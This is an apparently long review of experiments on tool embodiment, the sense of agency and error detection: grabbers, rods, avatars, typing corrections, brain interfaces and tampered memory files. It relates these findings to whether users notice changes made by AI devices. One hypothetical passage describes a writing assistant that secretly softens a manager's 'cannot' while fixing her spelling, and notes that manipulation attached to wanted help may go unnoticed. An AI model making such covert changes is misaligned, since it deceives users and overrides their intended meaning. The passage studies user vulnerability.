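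Researchers can test whether using a tool has changed the body schema by taking the tool away and seeing whether people move their bare arm differently. In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues, 2009), 14 people grasped a block 35 centimetres away, first by hand, then with a 40-centimetre mechanical grabber, then by hand again. After using the grabber, they moved their hands more slowly, reached top speed later and took longer to get to the block, but closed their fingers around it in the same way as before. A second group of 18 showed much the same changes, and in both groups the effect carried over to pointing, which nobody had practised with the grabber. The movements of 17 other people didn't change after they trained with a wrist weight as heavy as the grabber, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

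Cardinali and colleagues concluded that the brain now represented the arm as longer. To check, they blindfolded 12 people, touched each on the right elbow, wrist or middle fingertip, and asked them to point to the spot with the left hand. After using the grabber, people pointed to positions for the elbow and fingertip that were further apart than before.

In The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, the computational neuroscientist Michael Arbib suggested other explanations for the results. People might have slowed down because they were less confident after putting down the tool, and the touch test might have reflected a change in their sense of space rather than in their sense of their arm. Cardinali replied that people had used the grabber well from the start, without having to learn anything.

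Later work is harder to reconcile with the idea that tool use makes the arm seem longer. In *Emergence of sense of body ownership but not agency during virtual tool-use*, Jahanian Najafabadi, Küster and colleagues (2023) gave 34 people a headset that showed a virtual gripper, about 30 centimetres long, attached to their real hand. Before and after practice, the researchers pressed two points on each person's forearm and asked how far apart they were. After practice, people tended to report shorter distances along the arm, as if it had shrunk. The researchers suggest that the brain had fitted the gripper into its existing map of the arm, leaving less of the map for the arm itself. But the difference disappeared once they accounted for the type of feedback people got and the timing of the test. And if a longer-seeming arm and a shorter-seeming one both count as evidence that the brain incorporates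 tools, that idea is rather hard to refute. With some tasks, such as using a tool to gather and sort objects at speed, people's judgements of their forearms don't change.

### Feeling along a rod

The evidence from touch is stronger. According to Scientific American's *The Brain Senses Touch beyond the Body*, the neuroscientist Luke Miller was playing with a curtain rod in his apartment when he realised he could tell, without looking, where along the rod it had hit something. *Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body* (Miller, Montroni and colleagues, 2018) reports six later experiments with hand-held rods, four with ten people each and one with twenty. People located the point of contact very accurately, and more accurately when they moved the rod themselves than when something struck it.

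This is possible because a rod vibrates differently depending on where it is hit. It vibrates in several patterns at once, called modes. If x is a position along the rod and t is time, the rod's displacement is

u(x, t) = a₁(t)w₁(x) + a₂(t)w₂(x) + a₃(t)w₃(x) + …

Each w gives the shape of one mode along the rod, and each a gives the way that mode oscillates and dies down. A blow excites each mode in proportion to w at the point of impact, so it doesn't excite a mode whose w is zero there. For example, if a rod is free at both ends, a blow to its exact middle doesn't excite the second mode, but a blow a third of the way along does. The mixture of modes therefore carries information about where the blow landed, and it hardly depends on how tightly someone grips the rod. Miller and colleagues simulated the vibration sensors in the hand and found that their signals could convey this information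 to the brain.

People may locate touches on a hand-held tool using the same brain processes that locate touches on the skin. Miller, Fabio and colleagues (2019), in *Somatosensory Cortex Efficiently Processes Touch Located Beyond the Body*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that the brain processed touches on a rod and on the arm in similar stages. Miller and Farnè (2024), in *Extending Tactile Space With Handheld Tools*, re-analysed eight experiments and concluded that people can locate touch on a hand-held tool almost perfectly.

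People locate taps less well on a board. In *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*, Longo, Forde and colleagues (2026) tapped a square wooden board at 36 points while 20 people held it in the left hand and marked each tap on a picture. The researchers then plotted the marked positions against the true ones. A slope of 1 would mean that people were right on average, and 0 that they had no idea. The average slope was 0.84 across the hand but only 0.43 along it. In a second experiment, 18 people also did the task with the forearm turned through 90 degrees, and they were still better across the hand than along it. This suggests that the brain was using its map of the hand, since touch on the skin of the hand is also more precise across than along.

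People are very poor at locating taps on a table when they only rest a hand on it, so holding the object seems to matter. These experiments make Merleau-Ponty's claim that a blind man feels the kerb at the tip of his cane more plausible. But they don't show that anyone stopped noticing the tool, since the participants had been asked where the taps were and were presumably paying close attention to the rod or board.

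### Attention or extension?

Another test measures how much sights interfere with touch. A person feels a vibration on the thumb or index finger and reports which finger it was, while ignoring a light that flashes above or below. The task is harder when the light's position matches the other finger, especially if the light is close to the hand. *Bound by Experience* (Eck and Pfister, 2024) explains that after some practice with a tool, lights near its working end interfere too, and that researchers take this as evidence of embodiment. It also describes an experiment in which lights beside a cursor interfered with touch when people moved the cursor with a mouse or touchpad, but not when they only watched it move.

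The psychologist Nicholas Holmes has a simpler explanation, that people attend to where they are using a tool. In *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use*, Holmes, Spence and colleagues (2008) propose that when someone uses a tool to feel for something, her brain should process what she sees at the tool's far end more strongly. This requires no change in how the brain represents her body. In earlier experiments with 120 people, Holmes's team found that those holding a single tool on the right were more affected by lights on the right than on the left. The difference disappeared when people held a tool in each hand, as it should if a single tool draws attention to its own side.

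As *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip* explains, Holmes also considered three possibilities for the space around the hand: it might stretch along the whole tool, expand to include the tip, or move from the hand to the tip. If it stretched, lights beside the middle of the tool should interfere at least as much as lights at the tip. But when people had been using the tips, Holmes's team found more interference there than halfway along.

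Attention is a good explanation for the results with lights, but it doesn't explain Cardinali's results as well. Her participants had put the grabber down by the time she measured their reaching, and they wore blindfolds for the touch test. If using the grabber had only made the block look closer, they should have reached top speed sooner, but they reached it later. Attention to the tip of a rod also doesn't explain how people can feel where along its length something has hit it. Holmes later re-analysed seven experiments and found that the effects were small and the samples too small to detect them reliably. He questioned whether the test with lights could settle the matter.

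If he is right that using a tool draws attention to the place where it is working, people who no longer notice the tool may still be alert to what is happening at its tip. For example, a carpenter who isn't thinking about his hammer may notice sooner that a nail is starting to bend. This would help users of AI glasses scrutinize the glasses' descriptions only if they could also see or feel what was being described.

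### A faulty computer mouse

None of these experiments tested what happens when a tool goes wrong during use. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, tried to test Heidegger's account of breakdown in the laboratory. They searched a large psychology database in December 2009 and found no laboratory work on Heidegger.

Participants played a simple video game in which they moved a green dot with a mouse and a blue dot ran away from it. For a minute, they had to herd the blue dot, keeping it near the middle of a pen, while counting backwards by three out loud. About halfway through, the mouse malfunctioned for three seconds. The green dot still roughly followed the player's hand, but it jumped about at random around where it should have been.

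In the first experiment, six students played six times each with a marker on the ring finger so that a motion-tracking system could follow the hand. Dotov and colleagues wanted to know whether the hand's movements at one moment were related to its movements some time before. If each movement is unrelated to the ones before it, the series is *white noise*. In *pink noise*, quick variations are combined with slower ones in a particular proportion, so the influence of earlier movements lasts much longer. The researchers took the hand's sideways acceleration and analysed it as follows:

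1. They added up the acceleration values one by one to get a running total.
2. They cut the running total into blocks of n measurements and fitted a straight line to each block.
3. They calculated F(n), the typical distance between the running total and these lines.
4. They repeated this for different values of n and found the exponent α for which F(n) grows in proportion to n^α.

White noise gives an α of 0.5, and ideal pink noise gives 1. α was clearly above 0.5 while the mouse worked, both before and after the fault. During the fault, α fell significantly, to only just above 0.5.

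Dotov and colleagues regard movement close to pink noise as a sign that a system's parts constantly change one another's behaviour, rather than each doing a fixed job. So they concluded that the player and the mouse had worked as one system, and that the fault had partly broken it up.

The second experiment tested whether a fault drew people's attention to the mouse. Thirteen people played once each while counting down from 400, this time with a six-second fault. The researchers reasoned that attention is limited, so people who suddenly had to think about the mouse would have less left for counting. They excluded two people who let the blue dot escape and two who stopped counting during the fault and did not resume. The other nine counted more slowly while the mouse was faulty and returned to about their earlier speed afterwards.

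*The Over-Extended Mind?*, a paper on the ethics of such systems, describes the study as some empirical confirmation of Heidegger. The results fit his account, but they are weak evidence about what the players experienced. People would probably also count more slowly if the mouse worked perfectly but the blue dot suddenly became harder to herd, and Dotov and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that they tracked attention only indirectly and that other explanations are possible, though they find theirs the most plausible.

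The computer made the green dot jump at random, and a player trying to correct for random jumps would probably make more random hand movements. This could also explain the drop in α, whether or not the player and the mouse had ever formed a single system. On the other hand, the real drop may have been bigger than measured, because α was calculated over five-second stretches, and each stretch that covered the three-second fault also included at least two seconds of normal play.

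There is also no direct evidence that players were unaware of the mouse before it malfunctioned. Unlike Heidegger's carpenter, who is absorbed in the shelf, a student who has just learnt a strange game in a laboratory may be conscious of the mouse even if she handles it well.

Even if the interpretation is right, it applies only to obvious faults. In pilot trials, the researchers adjusted the jumps until they were obtrusive but still left the game playable. The experiment therefore gives some support to Naeem and Hauser's claim that people notice a tool that obviously fails. Wheeler is more concerned about failures that disrupt nothing. In this game, such a failure would be a pointer that drifted slightly to one side, or an altered result that looked like the player's own doing, as in later experiments with avatars and typing.

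### Control without ownership

The changes in neurones and movement don't show whether people feel that a tool is part of them, so some researchers ask them directly. In the 2023 experiment with the virtual gripper, people rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Three statements were about ownership, such as whether the tool felt like part of the body, and three were about agency, such as whether people felt they could control its movements. Researchers usually count an average above 1 as a sign that people have the feeling. Agency averaged 1.7 and ownership 0.0. A glove that vibrated when the gripper touched something helped people learn but had no clear effect on either feeling.

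Jahanian Najafabadi and Hommel (2026), in *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation*, asked similar questions about a real cane. They blindfolded 43 sighted adults who had never used one. In one task, participants searched a tabletop for a wooden block with the tip of the cane. In the other, they walked around an empty room, sweeping the cane from side to side. They answered on a scale from −50 to +50, and the researchers counted a feeling as present only if it scored at least 17.

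| | Ownership | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults, searching | −8.5 | 32.6 |
| Younger adults, walking | 7.5 | 34.8 |
| Older adults, searching | −0.3 | 24.1 |
| Older adults, walking | 16.6 | 19.0 |

All four agency scores were above 17 and none of the ownership scores were, although older adults' ownership score for walking came very close. It is hard to say whether age explains this, since there were only 16 older adults and, for safety, they practised each task for at most 10 minutes rather than 20.

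The questions may explain part of the gap. One agency statement, "I felt as if I could cause movements of the cane", is true of anyone holding a cane. One ownership statement was "I felt as if the cane was my hand", which a person might reject as false however natural the cane had come to feel. Still, the gap is large, and it appeared with both the virtual gripper and the real cane.

The two studies found different links between these feelings and changes in the body schema. With the gripper, people who felt more ownership tended to show a larger change in how they judged distances on the forearm, though the link fell just short of statistical significance for the main ownership questions. Agency showed no such link. With the cane, agency was more consistently related to bodily measures than ownership was, especially to how far people thought they could reach. So a change in someone's reaching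 or sense of touch is poor evidence that they feel the tool is part of them.

These participants were also beginners with at most an hour or so of practice, and ownership might grow with skill. Weser, Finotti and colleagues (2017), in *Multisensory integration induces body ownership of a handtool, but not any handtool*, adapted the rubber-hand illusion, in which people see an artificial hand being touched while they feel matching touches on their own. With chopsticks in place of the rubber hand, the illusion was stronger in people who were more skilled at using them. A woman who has worn AI glasses for six months might therefore feel more ownership than a student who has held a cane for twenty minutes.

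But using chopsticks well means moving them well, and movement seems to matter a great deal to whether something feels like part of the body. In four online experiments, Eck and Pfister had people move a picture of a hand across the screen with a mouse or touchpad and repeatedly rate how much it felt like part of their body. The ratings rose gradually while people kept moving it. When they stopped, the ratings fell nearly twice as fast as they had risen. Someone who wears an earpiece that names objects has nothing to move in this way, except perhaps her head. She might still come to think of its words as her own perception, but the tool experiments give little reason to expect it.

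### A cane makes no claims

One of Miller's rod experiments comes close to testing a tool that misinforms its user. Without telling the participants, the researchers made half of the rod from a material that wasn't rigid. People could still locate contacts on the wooden half, but not on the soft half, because it didn't vibrate as they had assumed it would. Miller and colleagues were studying how people locate touch, so they measured where people thought the contacts were. To study scrutiny, they would have had to ask participants which sensations they trusted and count how often people doubted each half.

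None of the tool experiments tested whether people question a tool less when it feels like part of the body. That would be hard to test with most tools, because a hammer or a cane makes no claims for its user to doubt. AI glasses do make claims, and a user might question all of them even if her brain treats the glasses as it treats her own hand, or believe them even if her brain treats the glasses as an ordinary object.

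## Do people notice when something acting as them makes a mistake?

Unlike a cane, which moves only when its user moves it, a robotic hand can move by itself, an avatar can make a gesture its user didn't make, and a phone can correct "teh" to "the" before its owner sees the mistake, so she still believes she typed it correctly. Psychologists have studied cases like these by secretly altering what people see themselves doing and testing whether they notice. Hardly any of the experiments involved AI, but they show what people check when something else contributes to their actions.

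### How people recognise their own actions

The usual explanation is the *comparator model*, which researchers first developed to explain how the brain controls movement. Suppose a woman reaches for a cup:

1. Her brain sends a command to the muscles of her arm and keeps a copy of it.
2. It uses the copy to predict what she will see and feel as the arm moves.
3. Signals come back from her eyes, skin and muscles about what the arm actually did.
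4. The brain compares these signals with the prediction.
5. If they match, she feels that she moved the arm. If they differ a lot, the feeling weakens, and she may sense that something has gone wrong.

Shibuya, Unenaka and Ohki (2018), in *The Relationship Between the Virtual Hand Illusion and Motor Performance*, had 18 people steer a virtual hand around a circle while the picture lagged 90 to 570 milliseconds behind their real hand. The longer the delay, the less people felt that they controlled the virtual hand, as the model predicts. At 330 milliseconds, they still tended to feel in control of it but no longer tended to feel that it was theirs. People also felt less in control when they moved more erratically, so delay didn't explain everything.

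So people may judge whether they caused something partly by how well things are going. In one rival theory, people see something happen that they intended and infer afterwards that they did it, without using the prediction. Other researchers combine the two theories and hold that the brain gives more weight to whichever clue is more reliable at the time.

The brain also seems to weaken sensations it has predicted, which researchers call *sensory attenuation*. This is the standard explanation for why it is hard to tickle yourself.

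The comparator model therefore seems to support two opposite predictions about a device that feels like part of its user. That feeling might make errors easier to detect. Someone watching a stranger reach for a cup has sent no command, but if the arm feels like hers, her brain may still predict the movement, and a miss would violate that prediction. Or the feeling might make errors harder to detect, because the brain responds less to whatever it expects, and that could include whatever a familiar device does.

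A simple formula helps to show when each prediction should hold. Suppose the brain subtracts part of what it predicted:

felt strength = actual strength − k × predicted strength

Suppose k is 0.8 and the woman expects a touch of strength 10. If the touch arrives as expected, it feels like 2. If it arrives at 11, it feels like 3. The error is a tenth of the expected touch but half of the expected feeling, so attenuation makes it stand out more. Attenuation should hide an error only if the brain's prediction is so coarse that the error still fits it. A device that takes a strange route to the cup will violate the prediction if the brain predicts each movement of the arm, but not if it predicts only that the hand will end up holding the cup.

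### An avatar that misses the cup

Pavone, Tieri and colleagues (2016), in *Embodying others in immersive virtual reality*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people who watched avatars make mistakes. According to a 2024 review, *The use of virtual reality as a perspective-taking manipulation to improve self-awareness*, participants sat in a virtual dining room and watched an avatar reach for one of two mugs, and the hand sometimes missed. In one condition, the avatar's arm seemed to come out of the participant's own shoulder. In the other, participants watched the avatar from outside.

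Two electrical signals normally follow a mistake: an early dip called the *error-related negativity*, and a later rise called *error positivity*, which researchers associate with conscious awareness of the mistake. Pavone and colleagues found the early dip when the arm seemed to be the participant's own, but the later rise was similar whether or not it did. They concluded that embodiment is closely linked to early, automatic error detection, and that people consciously register their own errors and other people's in much the same way.

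This partly supports the idea that embodiment improves error detection. But if the later signal reflects conscious noticing, people were no more likely to notice a mistake when the arm seemed to be theirs.

The avatar missed less often than it succeeded, so participants' brains might have been reacting to the rarity of a miss rather than to the error. *Error rather than its probability elicits specific electrocortical signatures* (2018) tested this with 25 young adults, who also had a first-person view of an avatar reaching for a glass. The researchers concluded that the brain signals reflected the error itself.

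A larger limitation is that the participants sat still. They sent no motor command, so their brains had no copy of one to use in predicting the arm's movement. They did know what the avatar was supposed to do, because they received instructions about each action beforehand. Kalckert (2016), in a commentary also called *Embodying Others in Immersive Virtual Reality*, compares this to an experiment in which someone stood behind each participant and reached forward, so the arms looked like the participant's own. When participants heard instructions that matched what the arms then did, they felt some control over the arms without moving.

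Kalckert also notes that participants felt more ownership of the avatar's arm when it grasped the cup correctly, and suggests measuring ownership and agency together to see how they interact. The experiment is good evidence about how the brain reacts when an arm that looks like one's own misses a cup, but weaker evidence about whether people who control an arm will notice its errors.

A later experiment found a difference in the opposite direction. In *EEG signature of breaks in embodiment in VR*, Porssut, Iwane and colleagues (2023) asked 19 people to turn their right wrist twice while a virtual hand either copied them or stayed still. Participants then kept their real hand still, and the virtual hand sometimes turned by itself. Their agreement that the virtual body felt like theirs averaged 73 out of 100 when the hand had copied them and 17 when it hadn't.

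In a direct comparison of the two conditions, the brain's error signals were larger when the hand had *not* copied the participant beforehand, but an overall test found no effect of embodiment. Porssut and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate, so the brain reacts more strongly when a hand that has already failed to follow the participant makes another wrong movement. Their task also differed from Pavone's because the hand turned for no reason, rather than failing at a task. The two experiments leave it uncertain whether embodiment strengthens or weakens the brain's reaction to errors.

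### Straight lines and typing errors

When people do move, they can correct an error without knowing it. In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) had people draw a line straight ahead with a stylus. A mirror hid their hand and reflected the line from a computer screen. On some trials, the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to one side, and people steered their hand the other way until the line looked straight.

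Afterwards, participants had to say which way their hand had gone. They grossly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the 13 misjudged even the direction. They were no better when they showed the direction by drawing a line with their eyes closed. Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that people aren't aware of the signals their own movements generate. The line on the screen was also straight, as participants had intended, so the result gave them no reason to wonder about their hand.

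People notice smaller errors when they have been warned about them. *Avatar error in your favor* (Delahaye, Blanke and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which an avatar's arm gradually rotated away from the person's real arm. The gap could reach 45 degrees before people noticed it if they hadn't been warned, but only about 18 degrees if they had.

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump's experiments with skilled typists, published in 2010, are closer to everyday computer use. While people typed words, the computer secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. When asked to report their errors, the typists tended to take credit for the corrected words and accept blame for the inserted errors.

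Their typing, however, slowed after their own errors, even those the computer had corrected, and not after errors the computer had inserted. Typists normally slow down for a moment after hitting a wrong key. Logan and Crump explained the result with two processes: an inner loop that controls the keystrokes and responds when a finger goes wrong, and an outer loop that checks that the right word has appeared. Under this theory, as summarized in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* (2016), typists rely mainly on the screen when deciding whether they made an error.

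According to National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*, Logan and Crump later asked the typists directly whether the computer might have corrected some of their errors, and about 20% still hadn't noticed anything unusual. Delahaye and colleagues report higher detection rates from the same work, about 85% for inserted errors and 55% for corrected ones. They add that warning people affected the results, which may explain why some of the figures are so much higher than others.

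The typists who blamed themselves for inserted errors had noticed that the words were wrong and were mistaken only about who had caused the errors. This hardly matters if the aim is to send a letter without spelling mistakes, because a person who thinks a mistake is hers will still correct it. It matters more over time, because someone who keeps blaming herself for a system's errors has no reason to trust the system less. In the earlier terms, she never gets an undercutting defeater.

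Corrected errors are different because the word on the screen is right, so the typist has no visible mistake to object to. She doesn't object, but her fingers slow down, which means she has registered the discrepancy at some level.

### Swapped fingers

Delahaye and colleagues designed a game to compare helpful and harmful interference directly. Twenty people wore motion-tracking gloves and a headset that showed them an avatar's hands on a table. Buttons slid towards eight of the fingers, and players had to lift each finger as a button passed over it. The game sped up when they did well and slowed when they made mistakes, so it stayed hard enough to produce errors.

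Sometimes the computer made the avatar lift a different finger from the one the player had lifted. When the player lifted the wrong finger, the computer corrected the mistake about half the time by showing the correct finger moving. When she lifted the correct finger, the computer occasionally showed a wrong one, so she missed the button. Players knew about these swaps, had practised recognising them and were supposed to press a foot pedal whenever they saw one.

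| Finger the player lifted | What the computer did | Button hit? | Cases | Reported as a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Nothing | Yes | 47,955 | 0.04% |
| Wrong | Corrected it | Yes | 1,060 | 4.3% |
| Right | Spoiled it | No | 2,196 | 33.6% |
| Wrong | Nothing | No | 1,766 | 13.5% |

Players reported a third of the harmful swaps but only 46 of the 1,060 helpful ones. (The paper's figure of 1.63% for helpful swaps divides the 46 reports by all of the players' own mistakes, including those the computer left alone.) Nearly all the helpful swaps involved neighbouring fingers, which may be harder to tell apart, but the gap remained among swaps of this kind, where players reported 31% of the harmful ones and 4% of the helpful ones. They were also less confident and slightly slower when they reported a helpful swap.

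The last row of the table shows that players were about three times as likely to blame the computer for a mistake they had made themselves as to notice when it corrected one.

The measures of sensitivity and leniency introduced earlier help to explain this. A player can see whether she has hit the button, but she has to work out whether the computer intervened. Pooling all the players, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.6 when the button was hit and 0.7 when it was missed, and leniency (c) is about 2.5 when it was hit and 0.8 when it was missed. By these measures, players could still tell helpful swaps from ordinary successes but were extremely reluctant to report them. Success seems to have increased their leniency more than it reduced their ability to detect swaps. The figure of 1.6 is probably too high, though, because the researchers attributed some pedal presses after ordinary successes to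 an earlier swap, which reduced the number of false alarms.

Some of that leniency was reasonable. The computer had intervened in about 2% of the successes in the table and 55% of the failures, so a player who knew these rates should have needed much stronger evidence to suspect it of helping her than of harming her. To test whether people are lenient towards help itself, researchers would have to make helpful swaps as common among successes as harmful swaps are among failures.

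Delahaye and colleagues argue that a simple comparison between movement and vision can't fully explain their results. In both kinds of swap, the avatar lifted a different finger from the player's, so such a comparison should have produced the same response to both. They favour a theory like Logan and Crump's, in which one process checks the details of a movement and another checks whether it achieved its purpose. When the computer corrected a mistake, the player saw the avatar lift the finger she had meant to lift.

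They did not ask players how far the avatar's movements felt like their own. They inferred that unnoticed swaps had little effect on players' sense of agency, but players may sometimes have been too busy to look, or have forgotten the pedal. The experiment also had no comparison group that felt less embodied in the avatar. It therefore shows that people overlook help from an avatar that moves with them, but not whether they would overlook it less if the avatar felt separate.

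### Moving a cursor by thought

A brain-computer interface lets a person control a device without moving. For *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) trained 15 people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping one hand. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and a program inferred from it which hand they were imagining.

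In the first experiment, with eight people, the researchers delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds and sometimes reversed its direction. When the cursor moved in the correct direction with no added delay, people said they felt in control on 84% of trials. With the longest delay, this fell to 58%. When the cursor moved in the opposite direction to the one the program had decoded, the figure was between 20% and 34%.

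So far this fits the comparator model. But when the program misread people's brain activity, as it often did, reversing its output sent the cursor where they wanted it to go, and they could feel strongly in control. In another condition the cursor moved at random, and people still felt in control on 39% of trials on average, though individuals varied a great deal. Felt control depended on how much of the time the cursor moved in the intended direction. After Evans and colleagues accounted for this, how accurately the program had read a person's brain activity explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in felt control.

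People can't feel the brain rhythms that electrodes pick up, so beginners may have little to rely on except the screen. Evans and colleagues thought that skilled users might rely more on internal signals. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) provides some evidence for this from one person with tetraplegia, a proficient user of a brain implant that moves the hand by stimulating the muscles. Activity in this person's motor cortex reflected whether the feedback matched the intended movement, and it varied with how much agency the person reported. Evidence from one user can't show how common this is.

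Flattering feedback can have a similar effect without a brain interface. In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements* (2021), people saw a ball that was supposed to mark the position of their hand. Placing the ball halfway between the hand and where the hand should have been increased their sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome* (2016), David, Skoruppa and colleagues found that interfering with the sound of a finger tap affected the sense of agency more than interfering with the visible movement of the hand.

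*Mine Works Better* (2021) describes earlier work in which brain-computer interfaces gave users better results than their brain activity warranted. This helped people who had been doing badly, but it made those who had been doing well worse at producing the right brain activity. The stronger users may have had less reason to refine a technique that already seemed to work.

Users don't always take credit for the result. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025), all seven participants felt they had only partial or low control over what happened, and one gave some of the credit to "an algorithm or an artificial intelligence". Users can more easily suspect that an interface is contributing to the result when it is unreliable, as EarSpeak was when it missed doors.

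### Help that people can feel

If people simply overlooked anything that helped them, a robot that improved their performance should leave their sense of agency intact. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, found that it doesn't always. They asked 24 people to steer a robot arm towards objects with a joystick, while a program blended their commands with its own:

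a_output = α × a_robot + (1 − α) × a_user

Each a is a velocity, and α is the program's share of control. The person steers alone when α is 0, and the program chooses the direction when α is 1, though the arm still moves only while the person uses the joystick. As α increased, people performed better but felt less agency.

In the finger game, a swap lasted only a moment, and players had to attend to the next button. People using the robot arm could watch for several seconds as it went somewhere other than where they were pushing. They also knew that a program was helping, since they had practised using a dial to adjust how much it helped. The researchers suggest using the angle between the person's command and the arm's movement to continuously estimate one part of lost agency.

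But the program always had the correct object as its target, so nobody had to notice it reaching for the wrong one. The experiment shows that people can feel a helper's involvement, but it provides little evidence about whether they would challenge its mistakes.

The timing of automatic help affects how much agency people feel. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025), 20 people without limb differences controlled a virtual gripper by moving a shoulder. When an object began to slip, they had to close the gripper as quickly as possible. On most trials, the gripper also began closing automatically, 0 to 600 milliseconds after the slip began. People felt more agency when this help came at about the time they would have reacted themselves, and they still performed better than without it.

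Participants could feel the gripper's force through a shoulder harness, so they were often aware of the help. Davis and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments on tapping and emergency braking, where well-timed assistance improved people's performance without reducing their sense of agency. People in those experiments seemed to credit themselves with the machine's actions, perhaps because they could not directly feel it acting.

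People use most AI assistants by giving instructions, and this seems to feel different from moving a hand. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied this indirectly by measuring *intentional binding*, people's tendency to judge the interval between their deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it was. In the first experiment, 36 people pressed a key, a computer voice announced a direction, and a square moved that way. The participants showed no binding for the square's movement.

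In a second experiment, 50 people either could press an arrow key to tell the computer to move a cartoon ghost left or right and win points, or had to press the space bar and let the computer choose at random. On average, they underestimated the interval between pressing the key and hearing the computer's reply by about 42 milliseconds, but not the interval between the reply and the ghost's movement. When Didion and colleagues asked who had caused the movement, though, people who had chosen the direction mostly said they had, and those who had pressed the space bar mostly said they hadn't.

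So people can conclude that they caused something without immediately feeling that they did it. An assistant that takes instructions is therefore less like a hand than the avatar was. But the computer in the experiment was a simple program that always obeyed a specific instruction, so participants had no chance to catch it doing anything else.

### When help changes something else

People generally notice interference that defeats their goal better than interference that serves it. The finger game is the strongest evidence, although its unequal rates of helping and spoiling may account for some of the difference. The detection rates for typing show the same pattern. In the cursor experiments, people felt in control when they got the result they wanted, even if they had done little to produce it. But people felt the robot arm's influence even though it served their goals. Help seems most likely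 to go unnoticed when it produces the expected result at about the expected moment and the user doesn't feel pulled in another direction on the way.

The help in these experiments had no hidden downside. The avatar's corrections did nothing except let players hit the button, so players lost nothing by overlooking them. An AI system, however, could serve the user's immediate goal while changing something she cares about.

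Suppose a manager writes, "I cannot reccomend this supplier." Her writing assistant corrects the spelling and also changes "cannot" to "would hesitate to". She was worried about the spelling, so she glances at the sentence, sees that the spelling is now right and sends it. If she expected only that the spelling would be correct, comparing the sentence with that expectation would catch a remaining misspelling but not the change in meaning.

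This is an extrapolation. A finger movement is over in a fraction of a second, but a sentence stays on the screen, and the manager knows what she meant to say about the supplier. She might well object if she reread the sentence. Researchers could test the idea with a version of the finger game in which some corrections hit the button but also give an opponent a point. If players reported these no more often than harmless corrections, it would suggest that achieving the immediate goal keeps people from noticing a correction's harm as well as its help.

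If it does, someone who wanted to manipulate a user would do better to attach the manipulation to help she wanted than to get in her way. A general warning might not protect her much. Delahaye's players knew exactly what kind of change to look for and had practised spotting it, yet still missed about 96% of the corrections. The manager has more time than they did but doesn't know what kind of change to look for.

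## Can people tell their own memories and ideas from what a device supplied?

Clark and Chalmers asked what Otto would believe if somebody tampered with his notebook. Psychologists have since tested a similar question, whether people notice when somebody tampers with notes they have just made. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes three experiments in which students typed words into a computer file and an experimenter secretly added another. The experiments didn't involve AI, but an AI system that tidies or summarises someone's notes could also add an entry they never made.

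### A word added to the list

In the first experiment, 72 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada each worked through four lists of about 20 unrelated words, as follows:

1. The student heard the words through loudspeakers, one every four seconds, and typed each into a text file.
2. The experimenter switched off her screen, and she counted backwards by sevens out loud for 30 seconds.
3. The experimenter switched the screen back on, and she wrote down on paper the words she had heard, looking at the file if she liked.
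4. Beside each word she wrote how confident she was, from 0% to 100%, that she had really heard it.

The experimenter did not alter the first three lists, so students had some reason to trust the file. While the student was counting, the experimenter typed an extra word at the top or in the middle of the fourth list.

All 72 students copied out the extra word, but 19 of them gave it a confidence of 0%. Risko and colleagues warn against treating copying as belief, since students may have thought they were supposed to write down whatever was in the file, and they lost nothing by doing so. The confidence ratings, which are more informative, averaged 79% when the extra word was in the middle and 46% when it came first, compared with 89% for real words. But students were less sure of first words in general, and gave even real ones only 70%.

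The experimenter then asked whether anything had stood out about the final list. Among students with the extra word in the middle, 86% showed no sign of having noticed it, compared with 56% of those with the word at the top. The experimenter then told them that a word might have been added and asked them to pick it out. When the word was in the middle, 28% succeeded, compared with 53% when it was at the top. Students who guessed would have been right about 5% of the time, so students could tell the extra word from the real ones to some extent, but not well.

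In the second experiment, 40 people did the same task with the extra word always in the middle, then took a surprise memory test without the file. In 60% of cases, they said the extra word had been on the final list, compared with 66% for words that really had been and 2.5% for new words. Many people therefore seemed to remember hearing a word they had only read. They also wrongly placed 40% of the words from the third list on the final one, which shows how easily people confuse similar sources even without any tampering.

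The third experiment dealt with the problem of copying. With the file in front of them, 120 people rated one word at a time, from "definitely not presented" to "definitely presented". They accepted the extra word about 78% of the time and real words 98% of the time. If rejecting a word counts as flagging it, their pooled sensitivity (d′) was about 1.3 and their leniency (c) about 1.4. They were nearly as good at telling wrong from right as user A in the first section's table, but far more reluctant to flag anything. That reluctance was reasonable, since files don't normally gain words while their owners are doing something else.

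Later, without the file, people in the third experiment said they remembered hearing the extra word in a little under half of cases, compared with 70% for words they had actually heard. The false memories were therefore less convincing than in the second experiment, but still common.

According to the University of Waterloo's *How 'offloading' information could expose our memories to manipulation* (2019), people rarely noticed the change. They rarely mentioned it unprompted, but they did treat the extra word differently. When it was in the middle, even people who accepted it took about 1.6 seconds to do so, compared with 1.1 for a genuine word in the same place. Similarly, Logan and Crump's typists slowed down after errors that the computer had hidden from them.

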